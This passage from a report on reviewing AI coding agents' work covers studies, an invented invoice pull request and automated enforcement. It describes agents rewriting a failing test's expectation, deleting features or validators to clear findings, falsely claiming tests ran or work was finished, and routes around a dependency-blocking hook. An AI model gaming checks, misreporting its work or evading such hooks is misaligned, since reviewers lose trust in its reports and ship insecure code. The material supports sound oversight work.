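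The total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times the earlier level, while the number of people reviewing grew to only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer therefore doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. Human review became less common and less detailed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
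| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Most of the extra work therefore went into reviews that left no evidence of what the reviewer examined. An approval without comment can still follow a careful reading, so these figures don't prove that reviewers stopped looking.

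Review declined across the company as the volume of changes grew, and reviewers don't seem to have cared less about AI-written changes in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those with the company's AI label received about 9% more human comments and were just as likely to get a human review.

These figures come from one company, chosen partly because it was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending, so they are closer to an extreme than an average. There are signs of the same trend elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. In a typical quarter, the share of pull requests with a formal human review was about eight percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use than for the rest. Comments per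 thousand changed lines fell for both groups.

Newman and colleagues also surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026. Thirty-five percent said that at least half the time they reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. Forty-seven percent said less thorough reviews were more common than before AI-assisted coding, while 19% said they were less common. Only about 9% of those invited responded, and people who were struggling with reviews may have been more eager to answer.

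Of the respondents, 33% said code that broke architectural or stylistic conventions had become more common, and 34% said it had become less common. Developers can report only the violations they notice, so these answers don't establish whether such code actually became more common. In the same survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent. A reviewer who concentrates on those is less likely to notice a misnamed test file or a missing documentation update.

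Automated review doesn't clearly reduce reviewers' workload, though it is the obvious way to cover what people no longer read. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, possibly because the busiest reviewers were the most likely to adopt it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The experts found a larger number of minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

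At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly as human review declined. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is little evidence about deviations that nothing flags, because someone has to notice that a change was wrong before developers can undo it.

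## How do experienced engineers find the deviations?

Experienced engineers mostly find deviations by reading the diff with the original request in mind, and they rely on the code more than on the agent's description of it. Many also watch the agent while it works and stop it when it goes wrong. Researchers have recorded these habits in some detail but have not measured how many silent deviations the habits catch.

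### How professionals supervise agents

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and then interviewed them. The developers chose their own tasks and had three to 25 years of professional experience, with a median of nine. The researchers also surveyed 99 developers with at least three years' experience, found through AI-related projects on GitHub. Both parts took place between August and October 2025, with models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

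Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Huang and colleagues describe all nine as working within their own field, though elsewhere they list one of the nine as working outside it. Three others had unfamiliar tasks and didn't necessarily read the code. They watched the agent's decisions and the running program instead, and two of them rejected packages that the agent tried to install. In a project that bans new dependencies, those rejections would have stopped the violation before it reached the diff. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the project.

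The developers also gave the agent only a few steps at a time. Two of them had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent do more than six at once, and the median across the group was 1.8 steps per prompt. After one or two steps, a developer still remembers exactly what the agent was supposed to do and can easily spot a file that doesn't belong in the diff. Such files seem to be common. Eight of the 13 developers said that agents may do more than asked, for example by creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unnecessary packages.

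This is good evidence of what professionals do, but weak evidence that their methods work, because nobody planted errors or counted the ones developers missed. The survey also had a 6% response rate and targeted people interested in AI tools.

### Diffs more than explanations

*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) observed 19 Microsoft developers using the Cursor agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 33 open bug reports and feature requests in projects they had contributed to before. The developers followed the agent's work live for 84% of their prompts. When a response contained code changes, they reviewed the diff 67% of the time and the agent's explanation 31% of the time. The three who had used Cursor before read the explanation after only 18% of such responses.

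The agent changed code after 38% of the prompts that didn't ask for code changes. Some of these changes were welcome, but others forced the developer to reject them and repeat the request. The agent also ran terminal commands after 10% of the prompts that hadn't asked for any. In one case it started new tests while a developer was reading a test log, and the run deleted the log. Someone who saw only the final diff might never have learned of the deletion.

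Developers who divided an issue into smaller tasks resolved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who gave the agent the whole issue at once. However, an issue counted as resolved when the developer was satisfied with the code, so a silent deviation the developer missed would still count as a success. That may explain why developers who tested or debugged by hand resolved 53% of their issues, while those who didn't resolved 60%. Testing may have revealed problems that the others never noticed, or it may not have helped. The groups were small, and Kumar and colleagues caution against generalising from the figures.

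### Reviewing code and approving actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. They weren't all experts, and the largest group had three to five years of programming experience. To review an agent's code, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% inspected diffs and 53% focused on understanding the approach. Only 38% relied on automated tests or CI. When a pull request contained a lot of AI-generated code, 57% paid more attention to whether the change was unnecessarily large or complex.

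Sixty-nine percent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents generate, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

The survey also asked about the actions an agent takes, such as running commands or opening files that contain passwords. Of the people who said they carefully read most or all of an agent's code, 61% often let at least one kind of action through without a close look, compared with 67% of everyone else. That difference is small enough to be chance. People who inspected diffs approved destructive commands and changes to production settings without reading them somewhat less often than other people did.

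When a rule is about running commands, such as "Never run database migrations against the shared server", careful code review can't make up for careless approvals, because the diff may look perfect even if the assistant broke the rule. Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited agent actions.

### Automatic approval and interruptions

Developers who use an agent a lot give it more freedom but also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including Claude Code sessions, and Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives the main figures. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work an agent does between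 two user messages.

Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate switch from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91% of turns still ran without interruption. New users also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action when the tool asks for approval. "Experienced" here means many sessions with Claude Code, not many years as an engineer.

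Users seem to object mostly after the agent has finished a piece of work. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts.

They also object to plans far more often than to single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic uses these figures to argue for replacing the prompts with its own classifier, and most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands. Still, if a plan mentions a new package or a file in the wrong directory, the developer can catch the deviation before the agent has written anything.

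Users leave much of what rule files cover to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change. Sessions with users rated as novices at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A model rated users partly by how often they corrected Claude, so the comparison doesn't prove that expertise caused the success. The ratings were specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counted as a novice.

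### What practitioners argue

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected blog posts and Reddit discussions about code review and used a language model to label the claims in a sample of 3,100. They used these claims to build a theory of how agents change reviewing, which they present as hypotheses to test. Three of the hypotheses concern how reviewers notice errors.

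Many practitioners say that polished code makes reviewers less careful. Agents usually write tidy, conventional code, and a reviewer who takes this as a sign of quality looks less closely at what the code does.

Scepticism makes developers better at reviewing an agent's output, though their reviews take longer. Practitioners say they become more sceptical after seeing an agent's output vary from run to run. If they are right, developers who have watched an agent follow a rule in one run and break it in the next should be better reviewers than those who have only seen it succeed.

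Finally, practitioners find agent-written code hard to judge because nobody can explain why it was written that way. Reviewers have to work out what the code is meant to do before they can check whether it does it.

Some practitioners want people to approve the high-risk changes and automatic checks to handle the rest. Agarwal and colleagues also report that when a team reviews only at a high level and no longer reads individual lines, it gradually stops understanding its own code, and its later reviews get worse.

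### A constructed pull request

The following example is invented. A company's invoice service is in `services/invoices/` and uses the web framework Express. Its AGENTS.md has four rules:

- Authenticate the caller on every endpoint.
- Add no dependencies.
- Leave existing tests alone.
- Change only files in `services/invoices/`.

An endpoint is an address where the service answers requests, and a dependency is an outside package the code needs. A developer asks the agent to let customers download their invoices as a CSV file, a plain-text format that spreadsheet programs can open. The agent opens a pull request with this summary: "Adds a CSV export at `/invoices/export` using the existing authentication. All 214 tests pass."

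The tests do pass, but the change breaks three of the four rules.

### Start with the requirement and the list of files

Before opening the diff, the reviewer writes down what the change should do and lists the four rules below it. In this case, a signed-in customer should receive a CSV file of their own invoices, and anyone else should get an error. The reviewer works from the original request and the rule file because the agent wrote the pull request's description. If the developer only typed the request into a session, a colleague reviewing the change may have to ask for it.

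The next step is to compare the request with the list of changed files. The command `git diff --name-status main...HEAD`, run on the pull request's branch, prints the list and marks each file as added (A) or modified (M):

```
A  services/invoices/export.test.ts
A  services/invoices/export.ts
M  services/invoices/format.test.ts
M  services/invoices/format.ts
M  services/invoices/package-lock.json
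M  services/invoices/package.json
M  services/invoices/routes.ts
```

Every file is in `services/invoices/`, which is enough to confirm that the agent followed the fourth rule. An export plausibly needs a new source file, a test for it and a line in `routes.ts`. The request doesn't account for the changes to `format.ts` or the two package files. The M next to `format.test.ts` means the agent edited an existing test.

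The reviewer needs to know how the project is laid out and which files a feature like this normally touches. Someone new to the project could still question the M next to the test file but might accept the change to `format.ts` as part of the work.

### Read changes to tests and configuration first

The change to the existing test is one line:

```diff
- expect(formatAmount(1200)).toBe('1,200.00');
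+ expect(formatAmount(1200)).toBe('1200.00');
```

The agent removed the comma from formatted amounts so that spreadsheet programs would read them as numbers. This made the old test fail, so the agent changed the test's expected result. A reviewer who knows the codebase will remember that the invoice page and the payment emails use the same function. Customers will now see 1200.00 instead of 1,200.00 there too, although nobody asked for that. The reviewer can confirm that existing behaviour has changed by restoring the old test and watching it fail.

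`package.json`, which lists the service's dependencies, has one new line for a package that writes CSV files. This breaks the second rule, which lets only the team decide whether to add a package, even an excellent one. To notice this, the reviewer needs to know where a project declares its dependencies and how to tell a new package from an update to an existing one.

Reading these files first makes sense because they are short and affect how far a passing test run can be trusted. Here, the reviewer finds two broken rules from two changed lines before reading any of the new feature's code.

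### Look for what is missing

The diff doesn't show checks that the agent left out, so the reviewer goes back to the requirement and looks for the code that fulfils each part.

The code in `export.ts` creates the CSV file and selects the customer's own invoices by filtering on `req.user?.customerId`, the signed-in user's customer number. But nothing in the file produces an error for a caller who isn't signed in, and `export.test.ts` doesn't test this case, although the tests for all the service's other endpoints do.

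To notice the missing test, the reviewer needs to know what a comparable feature in the same project looks like. An easy way to find out is to open the tests for a neighbouring endpoint. The missing test doesn't prove that the agent broke the first rule, since the sign-in check could be in another file.

### Trace each new entry point

An entry point is a place where a request from outside enters the program. The reviewer follows the request from there to the data it returns. In this example it enters in `routes.ts`:

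```diff
+ router.get('/export', exportInvoices);
  router.use(requireUser);
  router.get('/', listInvoices);
  router.get('/:id', getInvoice);
```

The function `requireUser` rejects callers who aren't signed in. Express works through these lines from top to bottom, so `requireUser` protects only the addresses below it. The new export is above it, so anyone can use it. The agent was right to put the export above `/:id`, which would otherwise treat "export" as an invoice number, but it should have put the line below `requireUser`.

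The reviewer then reads the database query. Because `requireUser` never runs for this request, there is no signed-in user and the customer number is undefined. The database library in this example, like some real libraries, ignores any filter with an undefined value, so the export contains every customer's invoices. The agent's test passed because the test database has only one customer.

This step needs the most specialised knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that order matters in Express could see `requireUser` directly below the new line and assume it covers the whole file. Someone unfamiliar with the database library would find the missing sign-in check but could underestimate how much data it exposes.

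### Write one test that fails if the rule is broken

The reviewer now writes a test for the broken rule:

```ts
test('export rejects a caller who is not signed in', async () => {
  const response = await request(app).get('/invoices/export');
  expect(response.status).toBe(401);
});
```

The code 401 means the server refused the request because the caller hadn't signed in. The test fails because the server sends the file with code 200, which means success. When the developer moves the export below `requireUser`, the test passes. It can stay in the project to catch later changes that expose this endpoint again.

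The reviewer should see the test fail before anyone fixes the code. Suppose the reviewer misspelled the address in the test as `/invoices/exprot`. That address doesn't match the new line, so the request would reach `requireUser` and get a 401. The test would pass while the real export stayed open to everyone.

The reviewer needs to know how the project's tests send requests and what the correct response is. A test that expects the wrong response can be worse than no test, because it makes the mistake look intentional.

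### Why the agent's summary is not evidence

According to the summary of the invented pull request, the export used the existing authentication. The same model wrote the code and the summary, so a misunderstanding about `requireUser` could easily affect both, and their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The summary's claim about the tests was true, but the 214 tests included the one the agent had rewritten.

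Agents' real summaries are often wrong too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 41% of respondents said they often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested also claimed to have run tests when the command log showed no such runs.

Challenging the agent doesn't necessarily help find deviations. One developer in *Sharp Tools* lost confidence in the agent because it undid any change the developer called wrong. If an agent accepts every objection, its agreement doesn't show that the objection was right.

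The assistant's summary is still useful as a list of claims to check, but the evidence has to come from the diff, a test run started by CI or the reviewer, or the session's command log.

### Which steps have evidence behind them?

The support for these steps varies a good deal:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Restate the requirement | Most surveyed developers compare code with requirements, and generic checks often failed in the silent-defect experiment |
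| Compare the changed files with the request | Studies show that agents make unrequested changes, but not how many this step catches |
| Read changes to tests and configuration first | Practitioners' advice |
| Look for what is missing | Practitioners' advice, though studies show that agents leave out required parts |
| Trace each new entry point | Practitioners' advice |
| Write a test that fails if the rule is broken | Practitioners' advice, with indirect support from the silent-defect experiment |

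Even the better-supported steps rest on indirect evidence, because none of these studies assigned some reviewers to follow a step and others to skip it. Generic checks failed in the silent-defect experiment, which is a good reason to start from the requirement and write a test for one specific rule. But the experiment didn't measure how much better reviewers would do if they followed the whole sequence.

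The reasons for reading tests and configuration first are mainly practical, since these changes usually take little time to read and some rules can't be checked any other way. Tracing entry points takes longer and depends heavily on the reviewer's knowledge, so it is easier to justify for an endpoint that returns customer data than for a change to button colours.

### How much does a spot check find?

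When a change is too large to read in full, reviewers may check a few functions and judge the rest by those. Suppose an agent writes 16 functions and breaks a rule in four of them, which is close to the average for the login task in McMillan's experiment.

A reviewer picks four functions at random. The first has a 12 in 16 chance of being fine. If it is, 11 of the remaining 15 are fine, and so on. The chance of missing all the violations is

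$$\frac{12}{16}\times\frac{11}{15}\times\frac{10}{14}\times\frac{9}{13} \approx 0.27$$

so the reviewer finds at least one violation 73% of the time. The chance depends heavily on how many violations there are:

| Functions checked, out of 16 | 1 violation | 2 violations | 4 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 24% | 45% |
| 4 | 25% | 45% | 73% |
| 8 | 50% | 77% | 96% |
| 12 | 75% | 95% | 99.9% |

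A spot check can find one violation and miss others. With four violations and four checks, the reviewer finds one on average and leaves three in the code. A reviewer who finds a violation therefore needs to check the other functions for the same mistake, and the rule may still be broken somewhere even if the spot check finds nothing.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every violation they look at. In the silent-defect experiment, participants fixed only 39% of the defects. If the reviewer recognised violations at that rate, the chance of finding at least one with four checks would fall from 73% to about 35%. Checking for one named rule at a time should help, because the reviewer then knows what to look for.

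The functions also have to be chosen at random. Reviewers who read from the top of a diff until they run out of time always check the same part of it. On McMillan's dashboard task, where compliance in component files fell steeply during the session, a reviewer who checked only the earliest functions would have found almost perfect compliance.

Spot checks work best for rules that apply to many similar pieces of code, such as a required comment or a naming convention, but badly for a rule that the agent might break only once with serious consequences. If the unprotected export were one of 16 new functions, a random check of four would miss it 75% of the time. It is safer to trace every new entry point and save random checks for rules where a missed violation does little harm. For a rule as simple as a required comment, a script can check all 16 functions on every change.

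## Which rules can be enforced or checked automatically?

Software can enforce a rule if someone can state exactly what would break it. Permission settings and hooks can stop a forbidden command before it runs, and CI can reject a finished change. For rules that need judgment, the only automatic check is an AI reviewer's opinion, and the best reviewers in a November 2026 benchmark found only about a third of the known defects. An agent can also pass an automatic check by deleting a feature instead of correcting it.

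### Block, reject or advise

Permission settings and hooks apply before the agent acts, so they can block the action. Linters (programs that search source code for set patterns), type checks and tests examine the code afterwards. If CI runs them, the project can refuse any change that fails. An AI reviewer (a language model that reads diffs) can comment on anything, but it may miss a violation or object to correct code.

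Four typical rules differ in which of these controls can handle them:

| Rule | Block the action | Reject the result | Offer an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new dependencies | Hook or permission rule on install commands | CI compares the lists of packages | Rarely needed |
| Run the linter before committing | Hook runs the linter | CI runs the linter | Rarely needed |
| Every endpoint checks the user's rights | No single action to block | Tests, for the cases someone has specified | Useful for cases without a test |
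| Keep the design simple | No single action to block | Rough substitutes, such as a limit on function length | The only automatic option for most of the rule |

### Permissions and hooks

Claude Code has three types of permission rules, which allow an action, ask the developer first or deny it. According to Anthropic, it checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. Denying a whole tool removes it from the model's prompt. Denying a command pattern such as `rm *` leaves the shell available but blocks matching commands when the agent tries to run them.

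A hook runs the team's own script, so it can apply conditions that a pattern can't express. It can deny an action, but Anthropic notes that a hook's approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule.

Blocking one route to a file may leave another open. According to University of Vermont guidance, Claude Code can reach the same files through its built-in file tools and through shell commands, and a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other. Limits that the operating system enforces are harder to get around. Teaching slides from UT Austin list Codex's `sandbox_mode` and Claude Code's sandboxed shell as examples, and say these limits hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

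### Stopping a new dependency

In the invented invoice export, the agent added a package for writing CSV files although the rule file said to add no dependencies. A hook could have stopped it. These steps adapt an example in which Anthropic blocks a destructive delete command:

1. The model requests the shell command `npm install csv-writer`. Before running it, Claude Code triggers an event called `PreToolUse`.
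2. Claude Code looks for hooks attached to that event. The team's hook applies to the shell tool and has the condition `Bash(npm *)`, so it matches.
3. Claude Code starts the team's script and passes it the full command.
4. The script finds an install command followed by a package name. It returns the decision `deny` and a reason, such as "New packages need the team's approval".
5. Claude Code doesn't run the command. It shows the model the reason, and the model can respond in its next step.

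The script has to allow a plain `npm install`, because that command installs the packages the project already lists. Commands the script allows still go through the normal permission checks.

An agent could get around this hook without trying to. It might use `npm i`, which does the same thing, or a different package manager. It could write the package's name into `package.json` with its editing tool and then run plain `npm install`. Anthropic calls the hook's condition "best-effort" and recommends permission rules for a strict ban, but a rule that denies `npm install` followed by a package name wouldn't block the `package.json` edit either.

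A CI check avoids this problem by looking at the result. The following script compares the service's packages before and after the change:

```bash
base=$(git merge-base origin/main HEAD)
list() {
  git show "$1:services/invoices/package.json" |
    jq -r '.dependencies + .devDependencies | keys[]' | sort
}
added=$(comm -13 <(list "$base") <(list HEAD))
if [ -n "$added" ]; then
  echo "New packages need the team's approval: $added"
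  exit 1
fi
```

The first line finds the commit where the branch split from the main branch. The function `list` prints the names in the two main package lists at a given commit, and `comm` keeps only the new names. If there are any, the script prints them and exits with code 1, which fails the CI job. An update to an existing package passes because its name doesn't change.

The CI check works for every tool and for human authors, but it runs late, when the agent may have already built the whole feature around the package, so it is worth having both. The team also needs a way to approve packages it wants. It should require approval for changes to the script, or an agent could edit the check along with the code.

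### The other three rules

The rule "Run the linter before committing" is meant to ensure that code passes the linter. A hook can run the linter after every edit, and CI can run it again on the pull request, so it hardly matters whether the agent remembers to run it.

The rule "Every endpoint checks the user's rights" can be checked automatically only in part. A test can send every endpoint a request without signing in and check that it is refused. This would have exposed the unprotected invoice export. But the test can't determine whether one signed-in customer should be able to open another customer's invoice. Someone has to decide who may see what and write tests with at least two customers. CI can then run those tests on every change, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include.

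A script can't check "Keep the design simple" because no fact about the code settles whether the design is simple. A linter can limit the length of functions, but an agent can meet the limit by cutting one clear function into six that are harder to follow. Competent engineers also disagree about whether an extra layer is needless, which depends partly on what the team plans to build next. A team can make part of the rule checkable, for example with "Add no new service without approval", but the rest still requires judgment.

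Claude Code also has hooks that send a question to a language model and act on its answer. A team could use one to block designs that the model classifies as too complicated. The hook would enforce the block automatically, but whether a design is too complicated would still be a matter of opinion.

It isn't always obvious in advance which rules a script can check, and some scripts in Voria and colleagues' study turned out to test something other than the rule.

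### Few projects go beyond text

Most projects that configure a coding agent only give it text to read. Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 32,564 active GitHub projects in February 2026 for files that configure Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Gemini or Codex. They found such files in 2,853 repositories and sorted them into eight mechanisms:

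| Mechanism | What it does | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context files | Give the agent standing text, such as AGENTS.md | 2,586 | 90.6% |
| Settings | Configure the tool, including its permissions | 290 | 10.2% |
| Rules | Give further instructions, mostly in Cursor | 238 | 8.3% |
| Commands | Store prompts that a developer can reuse | 169 | 5.9% |
| Skills | Bundle instructions for a particular kind of task | 158 | 5.5% |
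| Subagents | Define specialised helper agents | 131 | 4.6% |
| MCP | Connects the agent to outside tools and data | 75 | 2.6% |
| Hooks | Run scripts at fixed points | 42 | 1.5% |

Even the more advanced mechanisms were often just text. Skills can include scripts, but 85.5% of the 601 skills contained only an instruction file.

Galster and colleagues counted only files made for coding agents, so a project without hooks may still enforce its rules through strict linters and CI. Developers may also keep hooks in personal settings outside the repository. A settings file, meanwhile, doesn't necessarily deny the agent any actions. Still, the low figure for hooks suggests that few teams share controls that could stop an agent mid-session.

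### Do agents repair the violations a checker reports?

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested what happens when a checker shows an agent exactly where it has broken a rule. The study used 30 small pull requests in ten open-source projects written in C++, Rust, Python, TypeScript and Java. Twenty-five pull requests contained 31 planted defects in total, and the other five were correct. Most defects broke a project rule, such as a ban on console output in service code or a requirement that a new command come with a test.

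Wynter ran Claude Code with three models on each pull request, under three conditions. In the first, Claude Code worked alone, with instructions to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. In the second, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no finished fix. The checker also reported when Claude Code had removed a file that the pull request added. The third condition used the same checker with this deletion check turned off. Wynter ran every combination of pull request, model and condition five times, for 1,350 runs.

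A run counted as repaired only if every planted defect was gone, the feature was still there and the code compiled. The table gives the results for the 25 defective pull requests, with 125 runs per model and condition:

| Model | Repaired, alone | Repaired, with checker | Feature removed, alone | Feature removed, deletion check off | Feature removed, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 runs | 19 runs | 7 runs |
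| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 runs | 29 runs | 2 runs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 runs | 17 runs | 0 runs |

Fable 5.1, the largest model, removed the feature in 35% of its runs alone. This is partly because it was instructed to fix any problems in the change, and deleting the new file gets rid of the problem.

The checker helped most where the code didn't reveal the rule. Before the compile check, the three models working without the checker repaired the defect in 44 of 45 runs where it was visible in the code, such as a renamed function whose old name was still in use elsewhere. When the defect broke a rule about architecture or required tests, they repaired it in only 37 of 135 runs without the checker, compared with 121 of 135 with it.

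Agents also edited correct code. Without the checker, Sonnet 5.5 changed the code in all 25 runs on the five correct pull requests. Fable 5.1 changed it in 20 runs and removed the feature in the other five. With the checker, which reported nothing, no agent changed anything. But those agents were told to fix the reported findings, so they had no reason to edit the code.

Wynter also ran nine free tools, including Semgrep, SonarQube and ESLint, with their standard settings. They detected eight of the 31 defects, six of them through the Rust build and its linter. Three of those six were forbidden links between packages that happened to make the build fail. CodeAssure detected all 31, though for seven of them it found only part of the problem. It had each project's rules in advance, including rules covering the types of defect that Wynter planted, while the free tools had none. The comparison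 therefore shows the value of writing rules in a form that a tool can check, which several of the free tools also accept.

Wynter is affiliated with CodeAssure Labs, which develops the checker. She discloses this and took some precautions. Her team wrote the defects and the scoring rules before any agent ran, the scorer doesn't use the checker, and the outcome of every run is public. However, the same team built the scorer and the checker, nobody did a blind audit of the final code, and the agents' full records are available only under a confidentiality agreement.

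The comparison also favours the checker because agents using it could have a second session, while agents working alone had to discover many of the rules, since only four of the ten projects had an instruction file for agents. The study therefore can't show how much a checker adds when the rule is already in AGENTS.md. It is good evidence that agents can repair most violations once they know where the violations are, but someone without a stake in the product needs to confirm the size of the gain.

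### Passing a check without following the rule

A check tests for something observable that usually goes with what the team wants. An agent can pass the check without doing what the team wants, which researchers call specification gaming. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because deletion may be the shortest way to clear a list of findings.

If Wynter had counted every run in which the defect was gone, Fable 5.1 alone would have scored 80%. The deletion check catches agents that remove a defect by deleting the whole file, but not those that delete only part of it. Two Python pull requests had a validator, code that rejects bad input, in a place where it broke a layering rule. In 21 runs across the study, agents deleted the validator and kept the file. This satisfied the layering rule, but the program no longer checked its input.

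A check can also make an agent stop too early. One pull request had four broken calls to a function, but the checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Haiku 4.5 fixed that call and stopped, although it had fixed all four every time without the checker. The company has since changed the checker to report all four.

An agent can also pass the checks for simpler rules while defeating their purpose. It can satisfy the dependency check by copying a package's source code into the project, which leaves the team with the same outside code and no easy way to update it. Many linters let programmers switch off a warning with a comment, so an agent can pass the linter without correcting anything. In the invoice example, the agent made a failing test pass by changing its expected result.

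Teams can reduce the problem by pairing each prohibition with a test that the feature still works, and by having CI flag deleted files, disabled warnings and edited tests for a person to review. Each of these checks covers one known workaround, so someone still has to notice new ones.

### How useful are AI reviewers' comments?

Developers act on most of the comments AI reviewers leave, if marking a comment "resolved" on GitHub usually means they acted on it. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects. Project members marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

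Resolving a comment only closes the discussion, so these rates probably overstate how often comments helped. Cynthia and colleagues acknowledge that people may resolve useless comments and leave useful ones open. They cite an earlier study in which 60–70% of such comments stayed unresolved. The ranking is weak evidence of which tool is better, because Copilot often commented on documentation and alternative approaches, while most of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex concerned faulty behaviour. The paper gives December 2023 as the latest date for the pull requests, but most of the tools appeared later, so it is unclear which versions wrote the comments.

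The researchers also read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied. In 114, the developer had accepted the suggestion without marking it as resolved. In 112, the code was intentional, and in 67, the AI's comment was wrong. The projects' core developers, who know about decisions that the diff doesn't show, made most of the objections that the code was intentional. Only 7% of the unresolved comments had a reply, so the reasons for ignoring the rest are unknown.

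### Missed defects and false alarms

A comment can be useful even if the reviewer missed the worst problem in the change. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gave AI reviewers 174 real pull requests, each of which had introduced a bug that developers later fixed, and counted how often a comment identified the bug.

The two best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, reviewed each change and then reread it for anything they had missed. They found 33% to 34% of all bugs, and 46% and 49% of the severe ones. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1% of bugs even though 78% of its comments counted as useful, so a team could not tell from its comments alone how much it missed.

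*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), an earlier benchmark, found that eight leading models given only the diff identified 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when they also received the surrounding files. This suggests that models may struggle to check rules that require looking beyond the diff.

The false-alarm rate is much less certain. Pereira and colleagues had three language models judge whether each comment was useful. One judged 2.5% of the GPT-5-mini system's comments useless, and another judged 58% useless. Three human experts also disagreed when they sorted 60 comments into correct reports of the bug, other valid suggestions and noise. Each pair agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments.

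Newer models may find more problems, and so may reviewers that can run the code. The research systems in *CR-Bench-v2* could not run it, and that benchmark tests for bugs, not broken project rules. The closest evidence on rules comes from Wynter, who gave agents comments from Copilot's code review in its default configuration. Haiku 4.5 repaired 32% of runs with the comments and 26% without them, and Sonnet 5.5 repaired 46% either way. Custom instructions about the projects' rules might have helped, but Copilot had none.

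### Could enough automation replace human review?

Some developers argue that a team with enough checks no longer needs people to read the code. Human reviewers do miss many bugs. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an older study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the approved changes. Participants in the silent-defect experiment also failed to fix most of the defects. A script applies the same rule to every change, and a team can add more AI reviewers whenever it likes.

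Adding reviewers would work well if they missed different things. If each found a third of the defects independently, three would together find

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.70$$

or 70%, and six would find 91%. But AI reviewers that read the same diff, without the same background knowledge, are likely to miss many of the same defects. In the worst case, six would find no more than one does. Their false alarms would also add up, and someone would have to sort through them.

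More basically, a check covers only what somebody has specified. The free tools in Wynter's study missed 23 defects largely because they had no rules for those projects. Writing the rules requires someone who knows, for example, that a customer may see only their own invoices, or that background scripts should only coordinate. Someone also has to notice when an agent has passed a check by removing what the customer wanted. Pereira and colleagues therefore recommend that AI reviewers assist people rather than decide which changes to merge.

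Many individual rules can be left to automated checks. A script is likely to check indentation and compare package lists more reliably than a person, so nobody needs to do either by eye. If a change affects only formatting, passing the checks may be all the review a team needs. But a new endpoint that returns customer data still needs a reviewer who knows who should have access to that data.

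## What security flaws get through when generated code is accepted unread?

The most common flaws are protections that the agent left out or applied in most places but not all. A web address may have no login check, or a secret key may keep the default value from a tutorial. On two recent benchmarks, leading agents produced working code in about nine in ten tasks, but more than half of that code failed a security test. Few researchers have given people the same tasks, so these results show that unread code is risky, but not that agents write less secure code than programmers do.

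### Why one missed place is enough

Inconsistency does far more harm with a security rule than with a naming convention. If an agent names 49 of 50 functions correctly, the code is nearly as readable as with all 50 correct, but if it puts a login check on 49 of 50 endpoints, an attacker can use the one without a check.

The arithmetic is the same as for the required comment in McMillan's experiment. If an agent protects each endpoint with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, the chance that a service with 50 endpoints has no gap is

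$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

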